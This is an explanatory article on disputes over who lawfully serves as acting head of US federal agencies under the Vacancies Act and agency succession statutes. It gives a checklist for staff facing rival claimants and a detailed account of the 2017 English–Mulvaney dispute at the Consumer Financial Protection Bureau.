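# Contested acting leadership of United States agencies: whose orders staff should follow

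## How one agency comes to have two leaders

When the head of a United States federal agency dies, resigns or loses the job, somebody has to run the agency until the president nominates a successor and the Senate approves one. Several laws affect who that is, and they can lead to different people. In a number of disputes since 2017, two people have claimed to be the acting head of the same office at once, and staff have had to work out whose orders to follow.

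On Monday, 27 November 2017, employees of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises banks and lenders on behalf of their customers, received emails from two people who each signed as "Acting Director", according to Sweet and Lucey (2017), *Who is the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau?* Leandra English sent Thanksgiving wishes, and Mick Mulvaney then told staff to "disregard" any instructions from her. Mulvaney's email went to about 1,600 people, according to Fox Business' *Two Camps Assert They Each Have Control Over the CFPB*, and also asked them to inform the bureau's general counsel if English contacted them as acting director.

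An employee could not tell from the two signatures which email carried authority, because authority in a government agency belongs to the office, not the person. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) distinguished this legal authority from traditional authority, where people obey a chief out of personal loyalty, and from the authority of a leader whose gifts they think extraordinary. Under legal authority, people owe obedience to an "impersonal order" of rules, and to an office-holder only within the scope of the office. A civil servant who carries out the director's instruction is therefore obeying the directorship. It makes no legal difference that she has worked with one claimant for years, or thinks the other will ruin the agency.

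Weber also defined control in purely practical terms, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. Staff normally obey the person who holds the office, but in a leadership dispute a claimant can occupy the director's room and win everyone's cooperation without any lawful title to the post. *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2026), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, concerned two subpoenas, which are compulsory demands for documents. John Sarcone had obtained them as acting chief federal prosecutor for northern New York. The appeals court agreed with the trial judge that they were invalid because Sarcone did not lawfully hold the office. The trial judge did not have to consider the recipient's other objections, that the subpoenas were retaliatory and far too broad. According to the government, Sarcone was still running the prosecutors'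 office on the day of the appeal ruling.

### Senate-confirmed offices and the people who fill in

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates high federal officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may instead let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior officers". By the Second Circuit's count, about 1,000 executive branch posts still require Senate confirmation. They include the heads of departments and lower posts such as the US attorneys, who run the federal prosecutors' offices in the country's 94 judicial districts.

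Alexander Hamilton, whom the court quoted, defended the Senate's role in appointments as "an excellent check upon a spirit of favoritism in the President". Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor who studies temporary officials, gave a more practical reason in Stanford Law School's September 2026 podcast *Who Fills In When Federal Jobs Are Vacant?* She said that senators want a say in who runs the US attorneys' offices in their home states.

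A vacancy arises when the holder of such an office dies, resigns or otherwise becomes unable to do the job. An acting officer then performs the duties temporarily. Acting officers are needed because the president may not settle quickly on a nominee and the Senate may be unable or unwilling to confirm one, yet neither may want the work to stop, as the Supreme Court observed in *National Labor Relations Board v. SW General, Inc* (2017), the leading case on acting service. Usually there is only one acting leader, so staff know who is in charge. In November 2026, for example, the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, was due to lead the White House cyber office as well while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaited a Senate vote, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*.

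Courts have usually held that an acting officer has the same authority as the officer whose place he or she takes, as Valerie Brannon explains in *The Vacancies Act* (2026), a Congressional Research Service overview written for Congress. Whoever wins a contest for the acting post therefore gets the full powers of the office while the post lasts. Presidents have seen the appeal of acting officials. O'Connell recalled President Trump saying in his first term that he loved his "actings" because they gave him more flexibility. But even respected acting officials often lack the standing that Senate approval brings, and relying on them can invite lawsuits against government actions, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Updating the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*.

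### The law of 1868 and the law of 1998

Congress has permitted stand-ins since George Washington's first term. An act of 1792 let the president temporarily put "any person or persons" into vacant posts at the departments of State, Treasury and War, and in 1795 Congress limited their service to six months. The Vacancies Act of 1868 covered many more offices but set much tighter terms. The departed officer's first assistant, meaning the top deputy, took over by default, and the president could substitute only someone who held another Senate-confirmed office. In either case, the stand-in could generally serve for ten days, which Congress raised to thirty in 1891.

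The law was meant to stop presidents from avoiding Senate confirmation by delaying nominations, according to *The New Vacancies Act*, a report for Congress (Rosenberg, 1998). For about a century, Attorneys General read the law as strictly as it was written. Once its time limit expired, the office stayed empty and nobody could lawfully use its powers.

In 1973 the Justice Department argued instead that the Vacancies Act was only one way to cover a vacancy. Every executive department has a statute that gives all the department's functions to its head and lets the head assign them to subordinates. The Justice Department reasoned that a head could therefore assign the duties of a vacant office to anyone the head chose, for as long as seemed useful. Assigning duties this way, without putting anyone in the office, is called delegation, and it has remained the main alternative to acting service.

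Rosenberg thought the argument unsupportable. The Justice Department traced its power to its founding law of 1870, but that law's sponsors wanted to gather the government's scattered lawyers under one chief and were not concerned with vacancies. The law also named the Solicitor General to stand in for an absent Attorney General. Rosenberg took this as a sign that Congress had the Vacancies Act in mind and meant to work within it. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, also insisted that the Act was the only route unless another statute specifically provided one.

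In 1988 Congress tried to end the dispute by extending the Act to all executive agencies and letting acting officials serve for 120 days, not counting time when a nomination was pending. In 1989 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, said the department would keep to its view.

Rosenberg found that on 28 February 1998, acting officials held 64 of the 320 Senate-confirmed posts in the 14 executive departments, or 20 percent. Of these officials, 43 had passed the 120-day limit, and one at the Commerce Department had served three years. In *SW General*, the Supreme Court repeated the share as "approximately 20 percent" of such offices in "executive agencies", which is slightly too broad because Rosenberg counted only the departments.

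In December 1997, immediately after the Senate refused to confirm Bill Lann Lee as head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Attorney General made him its acting head. The appointment finally provoked Congress, and senators held hearings in March 1998. A reform bill failed on a procedural vote in September, and a compromise version became law in October as part of a large spending package.

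The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, now simply called the Vacancies Act, rejects the Justice Department's theory and is generally the only way to authorise acting service. The first assistant still steps up by default, but the president may instead direct certain senior officials of the agency, or any Senate-confirmed official, to serve. Acting service has a time limit. If someone performs the office's duties outside these rules, those actions have "no force or effect", and the agency cannot approve them afterwards.

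Congress wrote the Federal Vacancies Reform Act to stop presidents from filling offices for too long with people the Senate had not approved, not to settle disputes between two people claiming the same office. It also left other succession laws in force. The Senate committee that handled the bill listed forty of them.

### Where rival claims come from

One source of conflict is an agency's own succession statute, which names who takes over when the agency's head is away. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's statute makes the deputy director acting director in the director's "absence or unavailability". English was the deputy, and the president had chosen Mulvaney under the Vacancies Act. The dispute was largely about whether the bureau's statute overrides the Vacancies Act, a general law, or whether the president may choose between the two.

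In US attorneys' offices, the conflict is between judges and the Justice Department. The Attorney General may appoint an interim US attorney for up to 120 days, after which the district's judges may appoint someone to serve until the vacancy is filled. Before the current administration, judges typically kept the Attorney General's choice in place, O'Connell said, but recently some "chose different people, whom the president then fired".

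In the remaining kind of dispute, an agency's officials deny that the president's power to name a temporary head covers their institution. The Vacancies Act applies to executive agencies, and officials disagree about whether the Library of Congress is one. After dismissing the Librarian in 2025, President Trump named Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, to act in her place. The administration holds that the Library counts as an executive agency under the Act. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library, maintains that it does not, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Copyright Office Head Stay in Job for Now*. The Library's website meanwhile listed Robert Newlen as acting Librarian. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, noted that the Justice Department called Blanche the "acting Librarian of Congress" on the title page of its Supreme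 Court brief, while Perlmutter's lawyers called him the "person claiming to be" acting Librarian on theirs.

Presidents have at times also claimed more broadly that the Constitution lets them name acting officers regardless of statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, every court that had considered the merits of this claim by April 2026 had rejected it, though appeals were continuing.

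### Who speaks first and who decides

Courts make the final decision, but they make it late. Under the Vacancies Act, people usually challenge an acting officer's title by suing over an agency action that injured them, so the challenge has to wait for the action and the injury. Someone who claims the office can also sue, as English did, and get before a judge within days, but staff had both emails before the judge in that case had ruled on anything. The subpoenas from northern New York reached their target on 5 August 2025, and the appeals court ruled on 21 August 2026, by which time the grand jury behind them no longer existed.

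Government lawyers answer much sooner. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Office of Legal Counsel had advised the White House orally before the outgoing director's resignation took effect. The office confirmed that advice in writing on Saturday, 25 November 2017, in *Designating an Acting Director of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2017). That same day, before employees opened the rival emails on Monday, the bureau's general counsel, Mary McLeod (2017), in *Acting Director of the CFPB*, advised "all Bureau personnel" to act on the understanding that Mulvaney was acting director.

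A general counsel advises one agency and is the nearest source of legal answers for most of its employees. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) exercises the Attorney General's power to advise the president and the agencies. Its *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* describes its core function as giving "controlling advice" to executive branch officials. The office takes requests from the White House counsel, the agencies and other parts of the Justice Department, according to the department's *Office of Legal Counsel*, which does not list individual employees. A February 2025 executive order went further by making the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties" (White House, 2025).

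This early advice gives an employee considerable protection but is a less reliable guide to what a court will hold. The office that gives it works for the president, and in many of these disputes the president has chosen one of the claimants. Two opinions are also not always independent. McLeod reached her conclusion partly by adopting a 2007 Office of Legal Counsel opinion, which she found "on point and persuasive".

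Government lawyers have also been wrong about the Vacancies Act for years. The Act bars some people from acting in a post once the president has nominated them to fill it permanently. The Office of Legal Counsel and Congress's auditors both interpreted this bar as applying only to first assistants. Lafe Solomon was not a first assistant, so he stayed on as acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board for more than two years after his nomination in January 2011, and nobody else claimed the job. In March 2017 the Supreme Court held in *SW General* that the bar applies to every acting officer under the Act, and that Solomon had been ineligible from the day he was nominated.

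The executive branch's lawyers cannot settle the dispute at the Library of Congress, even provisionally, because their opinions bind the staff only if the Library belongs to the executive branch, which is what the two sides disagree about. The courts have not settled it either. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court let Perlmutter stay in her job for the time being, in two unsigned sentences that were expressly "not a ruling on the merits", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026).

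## Checking who lawfully holds the office

The Vacancies Act is only a few pages long, and most of it works as a checklist. Someone who has received orders from two people can check each of them against the questions below, in order. A claimant who relies on the Act must meet all of its conditions. A claimant who fails one may still hold the office under a different statute, so it is worth finishing the list before disregarding anyone.

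### Does the Act cover the office?

The central provision, section 3345 of the U.S. Code (*Acting officer*), applies to "an officer of an Executive agency" whom the president must appoint "by and with the advice and consent of the Senate". Congress defines an executive agency elsewhere as an executive department, a government corporation or an independent establishment, meaning a government body outside the departments.

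The answer is usually obvious, but in 2025 a trial court held that the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributes federal money to public radio and television, was none of the three. The Act therefore did not apply to it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Section 3349c of the U.S. Code also excludes some officers inside executive agencies from the Act. It excludes Senate-confirmed members of any "board, commission, or similar entity" that has several members and governs an independent establishment or government corporation. It also excludes commissioners of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, members of the Surface Transportation Board and judges of certain specialised courts. The exclusion for boards applies only to their members, so the Act covers the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board even though it excludes the board's members.

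Boards run both the Inter-American Foundation, which funds community projects in Latin America and the Caribbean, and the United States African Development Foundation, which invests in African enterprises. Lawfare notes that the Vacancies Act applies to neither. In 2025 the administration instead claimed that the Constitution lets the president name acting board members, and one of them, Pete Marocco, took charge of the African foundation. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that appointment probably unlawful, and in March 2026 granted relief to the organisations that had sued in *Rural Dev. Innovations Ltd. v. Marocco*. One of these, a grant recipient, could apparently reach no employee of the foundation except Marocco. When an "acting" board member gives orders to staff at such an agency, the title has no basis in the Act, and courts have so far rejected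 the constitutional argument for it.

### Is there a vacancy?

An office becomes vacant under section 3345 when its holder "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" its duties. Congress specified that the end of a fixed term counts. Sickness counts too, since a separate provision exempts vacancies "caused by sickness" from the time limit. Congress did not specify whether firing counts.

The Office of Legal Counsel has taken the position three times that the Vacancies Act allows an acting official to replace someone who was fired. Its 1999 guidance relied on remarks in the Senate debate that gave examples of an officer who was "fired, imprisoned, or sick". Its fullest argument is in a footnote to *Designating an Acting Attorney General* (2018), which defended President Trump's choice of Matthew Whitaker to replace Jeff Sessions. Sessions had resigned at the president's request, and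 the office treated that as an ordinary resignation. But it added that a dismissal would also have left him "otherwise unable" to serve. It argued that any other reading would leave a "troubling gap". The Act is the only way to fill most offices temporarily, so otherwise nobody could step in after a president urgently removed an official over corruption or national security.

Miller-Gootnick (2019), then a Harvard law student, makes the most detailed case for the opposite view in *Boundaries of the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*. The paper relies on a standard rule of interpretation, that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the items before it. It argues that "otherwise unable" therefore excludes firing, because death and resignation are outside the president's control and a firing is not. A president who could fire an officer and then choose the stand-in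 could create a vacancy and fill it without the Senate. Miller-Gootnick adds that Congress would not have needed a special sentence about expired terms if "otherwise unable" already covered every empty office. In the Senate debate, the senator who mentioned firing spoke after the House had passed the bill, and the next speaker gave a narrower account.

Judges have said very little about whether the Act covers firings. In November 2018 a federal trial judge in Texas, ruling on a challenge to Whitaker, remarked that firing Sessions would have made the Act "inapplicable". The judge gave no reasons, and the remark did not affect the outcome because Sessions had resigned. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, calls the relevant phrase in the Act "relatively broad on its face" and notes that Congress did not exclude firings. It also cites O'Connell, who concluded that the text, the legislative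 history and policy all favour including them.

The better reading seems to include dismissals. Miller-Gootnick's argument depends on which feature death and resignation are taken to share, and the Second Circuit chose a different one in its August 2026 ruling on Sarcone. The court applied the same rule to the same words and concluded that death and resignation are both "instantaneous events that create a vacancy". That description fits a dismissal equally well, although the court was deciding a different question.

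The dispute over whether the Act covers firings does little to help an employee choose between two claimants. If the Act did not cover them, the president's choice would lose the acting title, but so would the first assistant. Miller-Gootnick accepts this and suggests that Congress should let only the first assistant step up after a firing. Reading the Act to exclude firings would help a claimant only if a separate succession statute gave that person the job. It can also be unclear whether an official was fired. When David Shulkin left as Secretary of Veterans Affairs in 2018, he said he was fired and the White House said he resigned.

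### Is the claimant someone the Act allows?

If the president does nothing, the first assistant takes over automatically. Congress did not define "first assistant," but for some offices a statute or regulation identifies who it is. The Deputy Attorney General is first assistant to the Attorney General, and elsewhere in the Justice Department it is the principal deputy. Where several deputies have equal rank, there may be no first assistant, as a trial court found in 2022 for the National Park Service.

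It is also disputed whether a deputy appointed after the vacancy arises takes over automatically. The Second Circuit held that only a first assistant already in place at that time does. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by government lawyers Sauer, Duva and colleagues, asks the Supreme Court to rule on that question.

The president can set the default aside in two ways. One is to direct someone who already holds another Senate-confirmed office, in any agency, to act. The other is to direct a senior officer or employee of the same agency, who must meet two conditions:

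- The person worked in the agency for at least 90 days during the 365 days before the vacancy.
- The position held during that time paid at least the minimum rate for GS-15, the top grade of the government's general pay scale.

Whitaker qualified to serve as acting Attorney General because he had worked in the department for over a year, at a high enough grade, as the Attorney General's chief of staff. He could not qualify as first assistant, because the Deputy Attorney General held that position, or as a Senate-confirmed official, because he had left his post as a US attorney in 2009.

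Both powers belong to "the President (and only the President)", so a memo from a cabinet secretary is not enough. But the president's direction may be years old. Many agencies have a standing order of succession, a presidential list of the posts whose holders take over in turn. When the Director of National Intelligence and the principal deputy both resigned in August 2019, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) advised that a 2013 list was "an advance exercise of the President's authority", so the head of the National Counterterrorism Center would have taken over without a new decision. Some courts have accepted standing lists as presidential directions.

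The U.S. Code prints an index of these orders, but readers should look for the latest version. The Justice Department's order changed three times between 13 January and 31 March 2017, around the change of presidents. Sometimes there is no formal document. The Texas judge who considered Whitaker's designation found no official order and had only the president's tweets to examine.

When a first assistant and the president's choice are both eligible for the same vacancy, the president's choice prevails under the Act, because each of the president's powers applies "notwithstanding paragraph (1)", the paragraph that gives the job to the first assistant. A first assistant can therefore lawfully become acting head and be replaced the same day. Unless another statute gives the first assistant a stronger claim, staff should follow the person the president has directed to act.

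### Has the president nominated the claimant for the permanent job?

Under section 3345(b), most people cannot serve as acting officer while nominated for the same office. A nominee may do so only if he or she was first assistant for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy, or is a first assistant whom the Senate confirmed to that post.

*SW General* decided how far the bar reaches. Lafe Solomon was a senior employee of the National Labor Relations Board when the president chose him as its acting general counsel on 21 June 2010. The president nominated him for the post in January 2011, later resubmitted his name, and eventually withdrew it in favour of someone else. Solomon remained acting general counsel until 4 November 2013, according to Ballotpedia's *NLRB v. SW General Inc*. SW General, an ambulance company, challenged a complaint issued under Solomon's authority, arguing that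 this authority had ended with his nomination because he had never been first assistant.

The government relied on the bar's opening words, "Notwithstanding subsection (a)(1)". Subsection (a)(1) covers first assistants, so the government argued that the bar restricted only them and that people the president had chosen could keep serving. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed to the words that follow, which say that a "person" may not serve as an acting officer "under this section". The section contains all three routes to acting service, so the bar applies to all three. "Notwithstanding" only establishes which rule wins if two conflict, and does not limit the bar to subsection (a)(1).

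The government also relied on past practice, but SCOTUSblog reported that its 112 examples made up less than two percent of the nominations since 1998. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented, arguing that a bar that mentions only first assistants overrides only the rule about first assistants.

The bar on nominees serving as acting heads is now one of the easiest conditions to check, because the Senate publishes the nominations it receives. It takes effect when the president "submits" a name, not when he announces one. Agencies seem to plan around it. Noel Francisco joined the Solicitor General's office as principal deputy in January 2017, too late to meet the 90-day condition, and became Acting Solicitor General. When the president announced in March that he would nominate Francisco as Solicitor General, Francisco moved to another post and Jeffrey Wall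 became acting head. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Justice Department may have done this to comply with the Act.

Withdrawing a person's nomination does not necessarily allow them to serve in the acting role again. One federal appeals court has held that the bar on their acting service lasts for the rest of the vacancy.

### Has the time run out?

Under section 3346 of the U.S. Code, *Time limitation*, an acting officer may serve "for no longer than 210 days beginning on the date the vacancy occurs". The 210-day period does not restart when a new person takes over the acting role, and it runs even if nobody is acting.

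At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, Richard Cordray's resignation as director took effect at the end of 24 November 2017, according to the Office of Legal Counsel (2017). The first day of the vacancy was therefore Saturday, 25 November, and the 210th was Friday, 22 June 2018. Unless the president had sent the Senate a nominee by then, Mulvaney's authority under the Act would have run out. If the Senate is not in session on the last day, the deadline moves to the second day on which it is next in session and receiving nominations.

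An acting officer may serve while a first or second nomination is pending, however long the Senate takes. If the Senate rejects or returns either nomination, or the president withdraws it, the officer may serve for another 210 days. A third nomination brings no more time. If the first 210 days run out before the president nominates anyone, a later nomination restores the power to serve, as six federal appeals courts have held. An acting officer can therefore serve lawfully for years, sometimes with a gap during which they have no authority under the Act.

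Section 3349a gives a new president extra time for any vacancy that exists during the 60 days beginning on inauguration day. The 210-day period starts 90 days after the inauguration or the start of the vacancy, whichever is later, which makes about 300 days in all.

The US attorney for northern New York, Carla Freedman, left on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the inauguration. Because the vacancy arose so soon after the inauguration, the 210-day limit on acting service began 90 days later, on 18 May, and ended on 13 December 2025. That was a Saturday, so the rule about Senate sittings may have added a few days. The Justice Department made Sarcone first assistant in July 2025 and recorded the reason as acting service "for a 210-day period". A new period starting then would have lasted into February 2026, but the Act does not restart the limit for each new acting officer. By the time of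 the Second Circuit's ruling, the government accepted that the time limit had passed.

When a vacancy lasts from one administration to the next, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, holds that the previous president's nominations count toward the limit of two. The Office of Legal Counsel disagrees and says the count restarts under a new president.

### Does another statute name someone?

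The Act is "the exclusive means" of authorising acting service in the offices it covers, with a few exceptions in section 3347. One is a recess appointment, which a president makes while the Senate is away. The more common exception is a statute that "expressly" designates an acting officer for a particular post, or lets the president, a court or a department head designate one. An agency head's general power to assign work to subordinates does not qualify as an exception. Courts disagree about how much of a vacant office's work an agency head may delegate to someone who does not claim the acting title.

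Courts have usually held that an agency's own succession statute and the Vacancies Act are both available, so who serves depends on which law the executive branch uses. Under the Attorney General's statute, the deputy "may" take over, and the president was still free to choose Whitaker. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's statute, the deputy "shall" serve, but a trial judge held in *English v. Trump* that the president could still choose someone else. The statute for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the big mortgage companies, directs the president to pick one of three deputies. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Designating an Acting Director of FHFA* treated both that statute and the Vacancies Act as potentially available.

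Some statutes displace the Vacancies Act. The law for many inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, states that its section 3345(a) "shall not apply". The Homeland Security Act lets the secretary set an order of succession "notwithstanding" the Vacancies Act. An employee can check an agency's statute for words like these. If they are missing, the president's choice will probably prevail.

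A succession statute also sets its own conditions. Trial courts allowed a Deputy Secretary of Labor to act beyond the first 210 days because the department's law lets the deputy serve "until a successor is appointed". In six opinions between August 2020 and January 2021, judges concluded that the Department of Homeland Security had broken the Homeland Security Act when it designated its acting secretary. Several of the courts found that the appointee was not next in the department's own line of succession.

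### What an employee can look up and what needs a judge

Public records answer much of the test, and the remaining disputes are mostly about what the Act means.

| Question | An employee can look up | A court may have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act cover the office? | Whether the post needs Senate confirmation, and whether a board runs the agency | Whether an unusual institution is an executive agency |
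| Is there a vacancy? | The resignation letter or dismissal notice, and its date | Whether a firing counts |
| Is the claimant eligible? | Who was the top deputy on the day of the vacancy, and any presidential order or succession list | Who the first assistant is if no rule names one, and whether a later appointee qualifies |
| Is the claimant the nominee? | The Senate's record of nominations | Whether the bar always outlasts a withdrawn nomination |
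| Has the time run out? | The vacancy date, the inauguration date, past nominations and the Senate's calendar | Whether a new president gets two new nominations |
| Does another statute name someone? | The agency's own succession law | Whether that law displaces the president's choice if its wording is unclear |

Some facts in the middle column, such as a senior employee's pay grade and dates of service, may be in personnel files rather than public documents, so staff may have to ask the agency's human resources office. The best starting point for vacancies, acting officials and nominations is the Government Accountability Office's searchable database. Section 3349 requires agency heads to report all of these to the office and to Congress "immediately". But the office suggested in 2019 that agencies were not fully meeting this duty, so a missing entry proves little.

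Showing that an acting official has served past the legal time limit can be enough to remove them without a lawsuit. On 6 March 2018 the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, reported that Nancy Berryhill was serving as Acting Commissioner of Social Security in violation of the Federal Vacancies Reform Act's time limit. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the vacancy the next day. Shortly afterwards, Berryhill reportedly gave up the acting title and returned to work as a deputy commissioner.

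## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2017: two acting directors

Most of the questions on this checklist were easy to answer at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in November 2017. The bureau was an executive agency, its director had resigned, and the president's choice already held a Senate-confirmed office. The hard question was whether another statute gave the job to someone else. The dispute went to court within two days, so there is unusually good evidence of what the staff did while it was unresolved.

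### From Friday to Tuesday

Richard Cordray, the bureau's first director, left on Friday, 24 November. The bureau had been without a deputy director since August 2015, and David Silberman, an associate director, had been filling in, according to Banking Exchange. Cordray made his chief of staff, Leandra English, deputy director from noon that day, and his own resignation took effect at midnight. He told employees in a note that on his departure English "will become the acting Director" (Pincus, 2017, *The CFPB's Acting Director Is*).

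The same day, President Trump directed Mick Mulvaney, who ran the White House budget office, to perform the director's duties from 12:01 a.m. on Saturday. As a congressman, Mulvaney had tried to dismantle the bureau. The White House announced the choice at about 8:50 p.m. on Friday, some six hours after Cordray, the departing director, had told employees to expect a different successor, according to Judge Timothy Kelly's January 2018 *Memorandum Opinion and Order* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

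On Saturday, the Office of Legal Counsel and the bureau's general counsel, Mary McLeod, issued written opinions in Mulvaney's favour. McLeod addressed her memo to the bureau's senior leaders, to whom she had already given the same advice orally. Reuters soon reported on the memo, according to Fortune (2017), and the White House published it together with the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. An employee outside the leadership could therefore have learned of it from the press.

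On a Sunday conference call, the heads of the bureau's six divisions, including McLeod, agreed to treat Mulvaney as acting director. That evening English sued the president and Mulvaney and asked for an emergency order to stop Mulvaney from serving.

*Confusion and chaos engulf consumer agency* (Woellert, 2017) reports that Mulvaney arrived at about 7:30 on Monday morning, settled into the director's office and read briefing books. English was also in the building. The two sent rival emails that day, and Mulvaney ordered a freeze on hiring and new rules.

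On Tuesday, 28 November, English announced that she would spend the day on calls and in meetings with outsiders and bureau staff, The Washington Times (2017) reported. She also sent staff at least one more email as acting director. Mulvaney had already asked staff to forward anything further from her, "in any form", to the general counsel. He now wrote to everyone again, repeating that they should disregard her and apologising: "I feel terrible about you folks being put in this position." Talking Points Memo printed the message in *Mulvaney Tells CFPB Staff He's In Charge After Another English Email*.

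That afternoon Kelly, a Trump appointee, refused the emergency order. A White House spokesman then called English "a rogue employee", according to Fortune's *A Court Has Backed Trump's Bid to Replace the Head* (2017).

In December English asked for a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would have removed Mulvaney while the case continued, but Kelly refused that too on 10 January 2018. English appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *English v. Trump* follows the case there. Mulvaney went on running the bureau. About a year after he arrived, he handed it over to Kathy Kraninger, whom the Senate had confirmed as director, according to *A Treacherous Transition*, a chapter on the changeover. The bureau then no longer needed an acting director, so the post was no longer in dispute.

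### English's argument and the replies to it

English's lawyers set out her case in Gupta Wessler's *Corrected Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2017). It rested on the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the bureau, and ran roughly as follows:

1. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the deputy director "shall" serve as acting director in the director's "absence or unavailability".
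2. A director who has resigned is unavailable.
3. "Shall" is a command. It cannot be squared with the Vacancies Act, under which the president "may" choose someone else.
4. When two statutes conflict, courts prefer the newer and more specific one. The Dodd-Frank Act is twelve years newer and deals with this one office.

English also argued that Congress had set up an "independent bureau", and that letting a president install his own budget director to run it would defeat the purpose. The government answered that the Vacancies Act covered the vacancy on its ordinary terms and that Congress had not exempted the bureau, so the president could use either of the two statutes.

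The government's own lawyers largely agreed with English that a director who resigns is "unavailable." The Office of Legal Counsel found the wording odd because each of the forty succession statutes that the Senate committee listed in 1998 mentions a vacancy or a resignation, and the bureau's statute mentions neither. In 1978 the office had advised that "absence" normally means a temporary absence, so the vice chairman of the Federal Reserve did not take over when the chairman's term ran out. But in 2017 it thought, with some doubt, that "unavailability" was broad enough to include a resignation. McLeod called the point debatable and left it open because she thought the president could name Mulvaney in either case.

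Kelly was more sceptical. He observed that students are absent from school and travellers are unavailable on long flights only temporarily, whereas Cordray was not coming back. Congress had also used the word "vacancy" elsewhere in the Dodd-Frank Act. However, *Who's the Boss at the CFPB?* (Brannon and Cole, 2018), an analysis for Congress, cites a legal scholar's point that many statutes without that word have still allowed deputies to step in during permanent vacancies. Kelly did not settle the question. He assumed English was right about it and ruled against her on other grounds.

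The main disagreement was about what the word "shall" rules out. McLeod and the Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that when an agency has its own succession statute, the Vacancies Act is no longer the only route to acting service but is still available. The Senate committee had said the same about the forty statutes on its list. Several of those, including the ones for the Education and Treasury departments, also provide that the deputy "shall" take over. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ruled that the president could choose between the Vacancies Act and a separate statute when filling the top legal post at the National Labor Relations Board.

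English had good replies to this. The labour board's statute lets the president pick the acting official, whereas the bureau's names one. The labour board's statute is also older than the Vacancies Act, so Congress could not have written it to override the Act. Kelly conceded both differences. English also pointed to statutes that spell out the president's power to choose someone else. At the Social Security Administration, for example, the deputy takes over "unless the President designates another officer". The bureau's statute has no such words. As scholars cited by Brannon and Cole complained, the government's reading turns a mandatory rule into an optional one.

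Kelly's answer relied mainly on a different sentence of the Dodd-Frank Act, which applies all federal laws dealing with officers to the bureau "except as otherwise provided expressly by law". The Vacancies Act is such a law, so it applied unless Congress had expressly excluded it, and nothing in the Dodd-Frank Act mentions the president's power to name an acting director. English accepted that the Dodd-Frank sentence governed but argued, quoting an earlier Supreme Court case, that Congress does not need "magical passwords" to make an exception. Kelly replied that such cases involved an earlier Congress trying to bind a later one, while here the same Congress had written both the sentence and the provision about the deputy.

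English's argument seems to fail here. If a provision ordering one particular official to serve were express enough, as she could still argue, then almost any provision would count as an express exception and, as Kelly noted, the word "expressly" would have no effect.

Kelly also thought English read too much into "shall". The same law says the bureau's director "shall serve" for five years, yet a director may resign, as Cordray had just done, and the president may remove one for cause. In his reading, the deputy takes over by default, but the president may choose someone else.

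The preference for newer and more specific laws did not help English either, because courts apply it only when two statutes cannot be reconciled, and Kelly had reconciled them. The Office of Legal Counsel added that every agency's succession statute is more specific than the Vacancies Act, and that Congress still meant both to be available. A draft of the Vacancies Act would have preserved only the succession statutes already in force in 1998, but Congress dropped that limit, so a statute passed in 2010 could work alongside the Act in the same way as the older ones.

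English's supporters also cited the bill's history. The version that the House of Representatives passed in 2009 provided for an acting director under the Vacancies Act. The final law dropped that reference and created a deputy director instead, which they took as a sign that Congress had considered the Act and rejected it. McLeod was unpersuaded because the House provision belonged to a different design, in which a single director would have run the bureau for only two years before a commission took over. Kelly added that Congress might have dropped the reference because it thought the Act would apply anyway. Unexplained changes between drafts are weak evidence for either side.

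Brannon and Cole pointed out that even if both statutes applied, the president's choice under the Vacancies Act would not necessarily prevail over the deputy. The Office of Legal Counsel admitted that it could not regard either statute as "more mandatory than the other", but concluded that the president must prevail because otherwise the Vacancies Act would not be a real alternative. That overstates the problem a little, because even on English's view the president could have used the Act whenever the deputy's post was empty, as it had been for more than two years before Cordray filled it.

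Brannon and Cole suggested a neater way to reconcile the statutes, close to the one Kelly later adopted. The Dodd-Frank Act can be read as making the deputy director the "first assistant", who takes over automatically under the Vacancies Act until the president directs someone else to serve. On that reading, English may have been the lawful acting director for one minute, from midnight, when Cordray's resignation took effect, to 12:01 a.m.

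English objected that this would make the provision about the deputy almost redundant, since first assistants take over anyway. Kelly found that the provision was still useful because it lets the deputy stand in during short absences that the Vacancies Act does not seem to cover. It also has no time limit, while the Act has a 210-day limit, and it does not bar a deputy from serving as acting director after the president nominates them for the permanent job.

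Kelly accepted that Congress had made the bureau independent, but only in the ways the law specified. For example, the bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, and other officials may not control what it tells Congress about legislation. None of these protections concerns who fills in for the director. The law also did not bar the head of the budget office from the job, because it only prohibited the bureau's director from working for banks and certain other companies.

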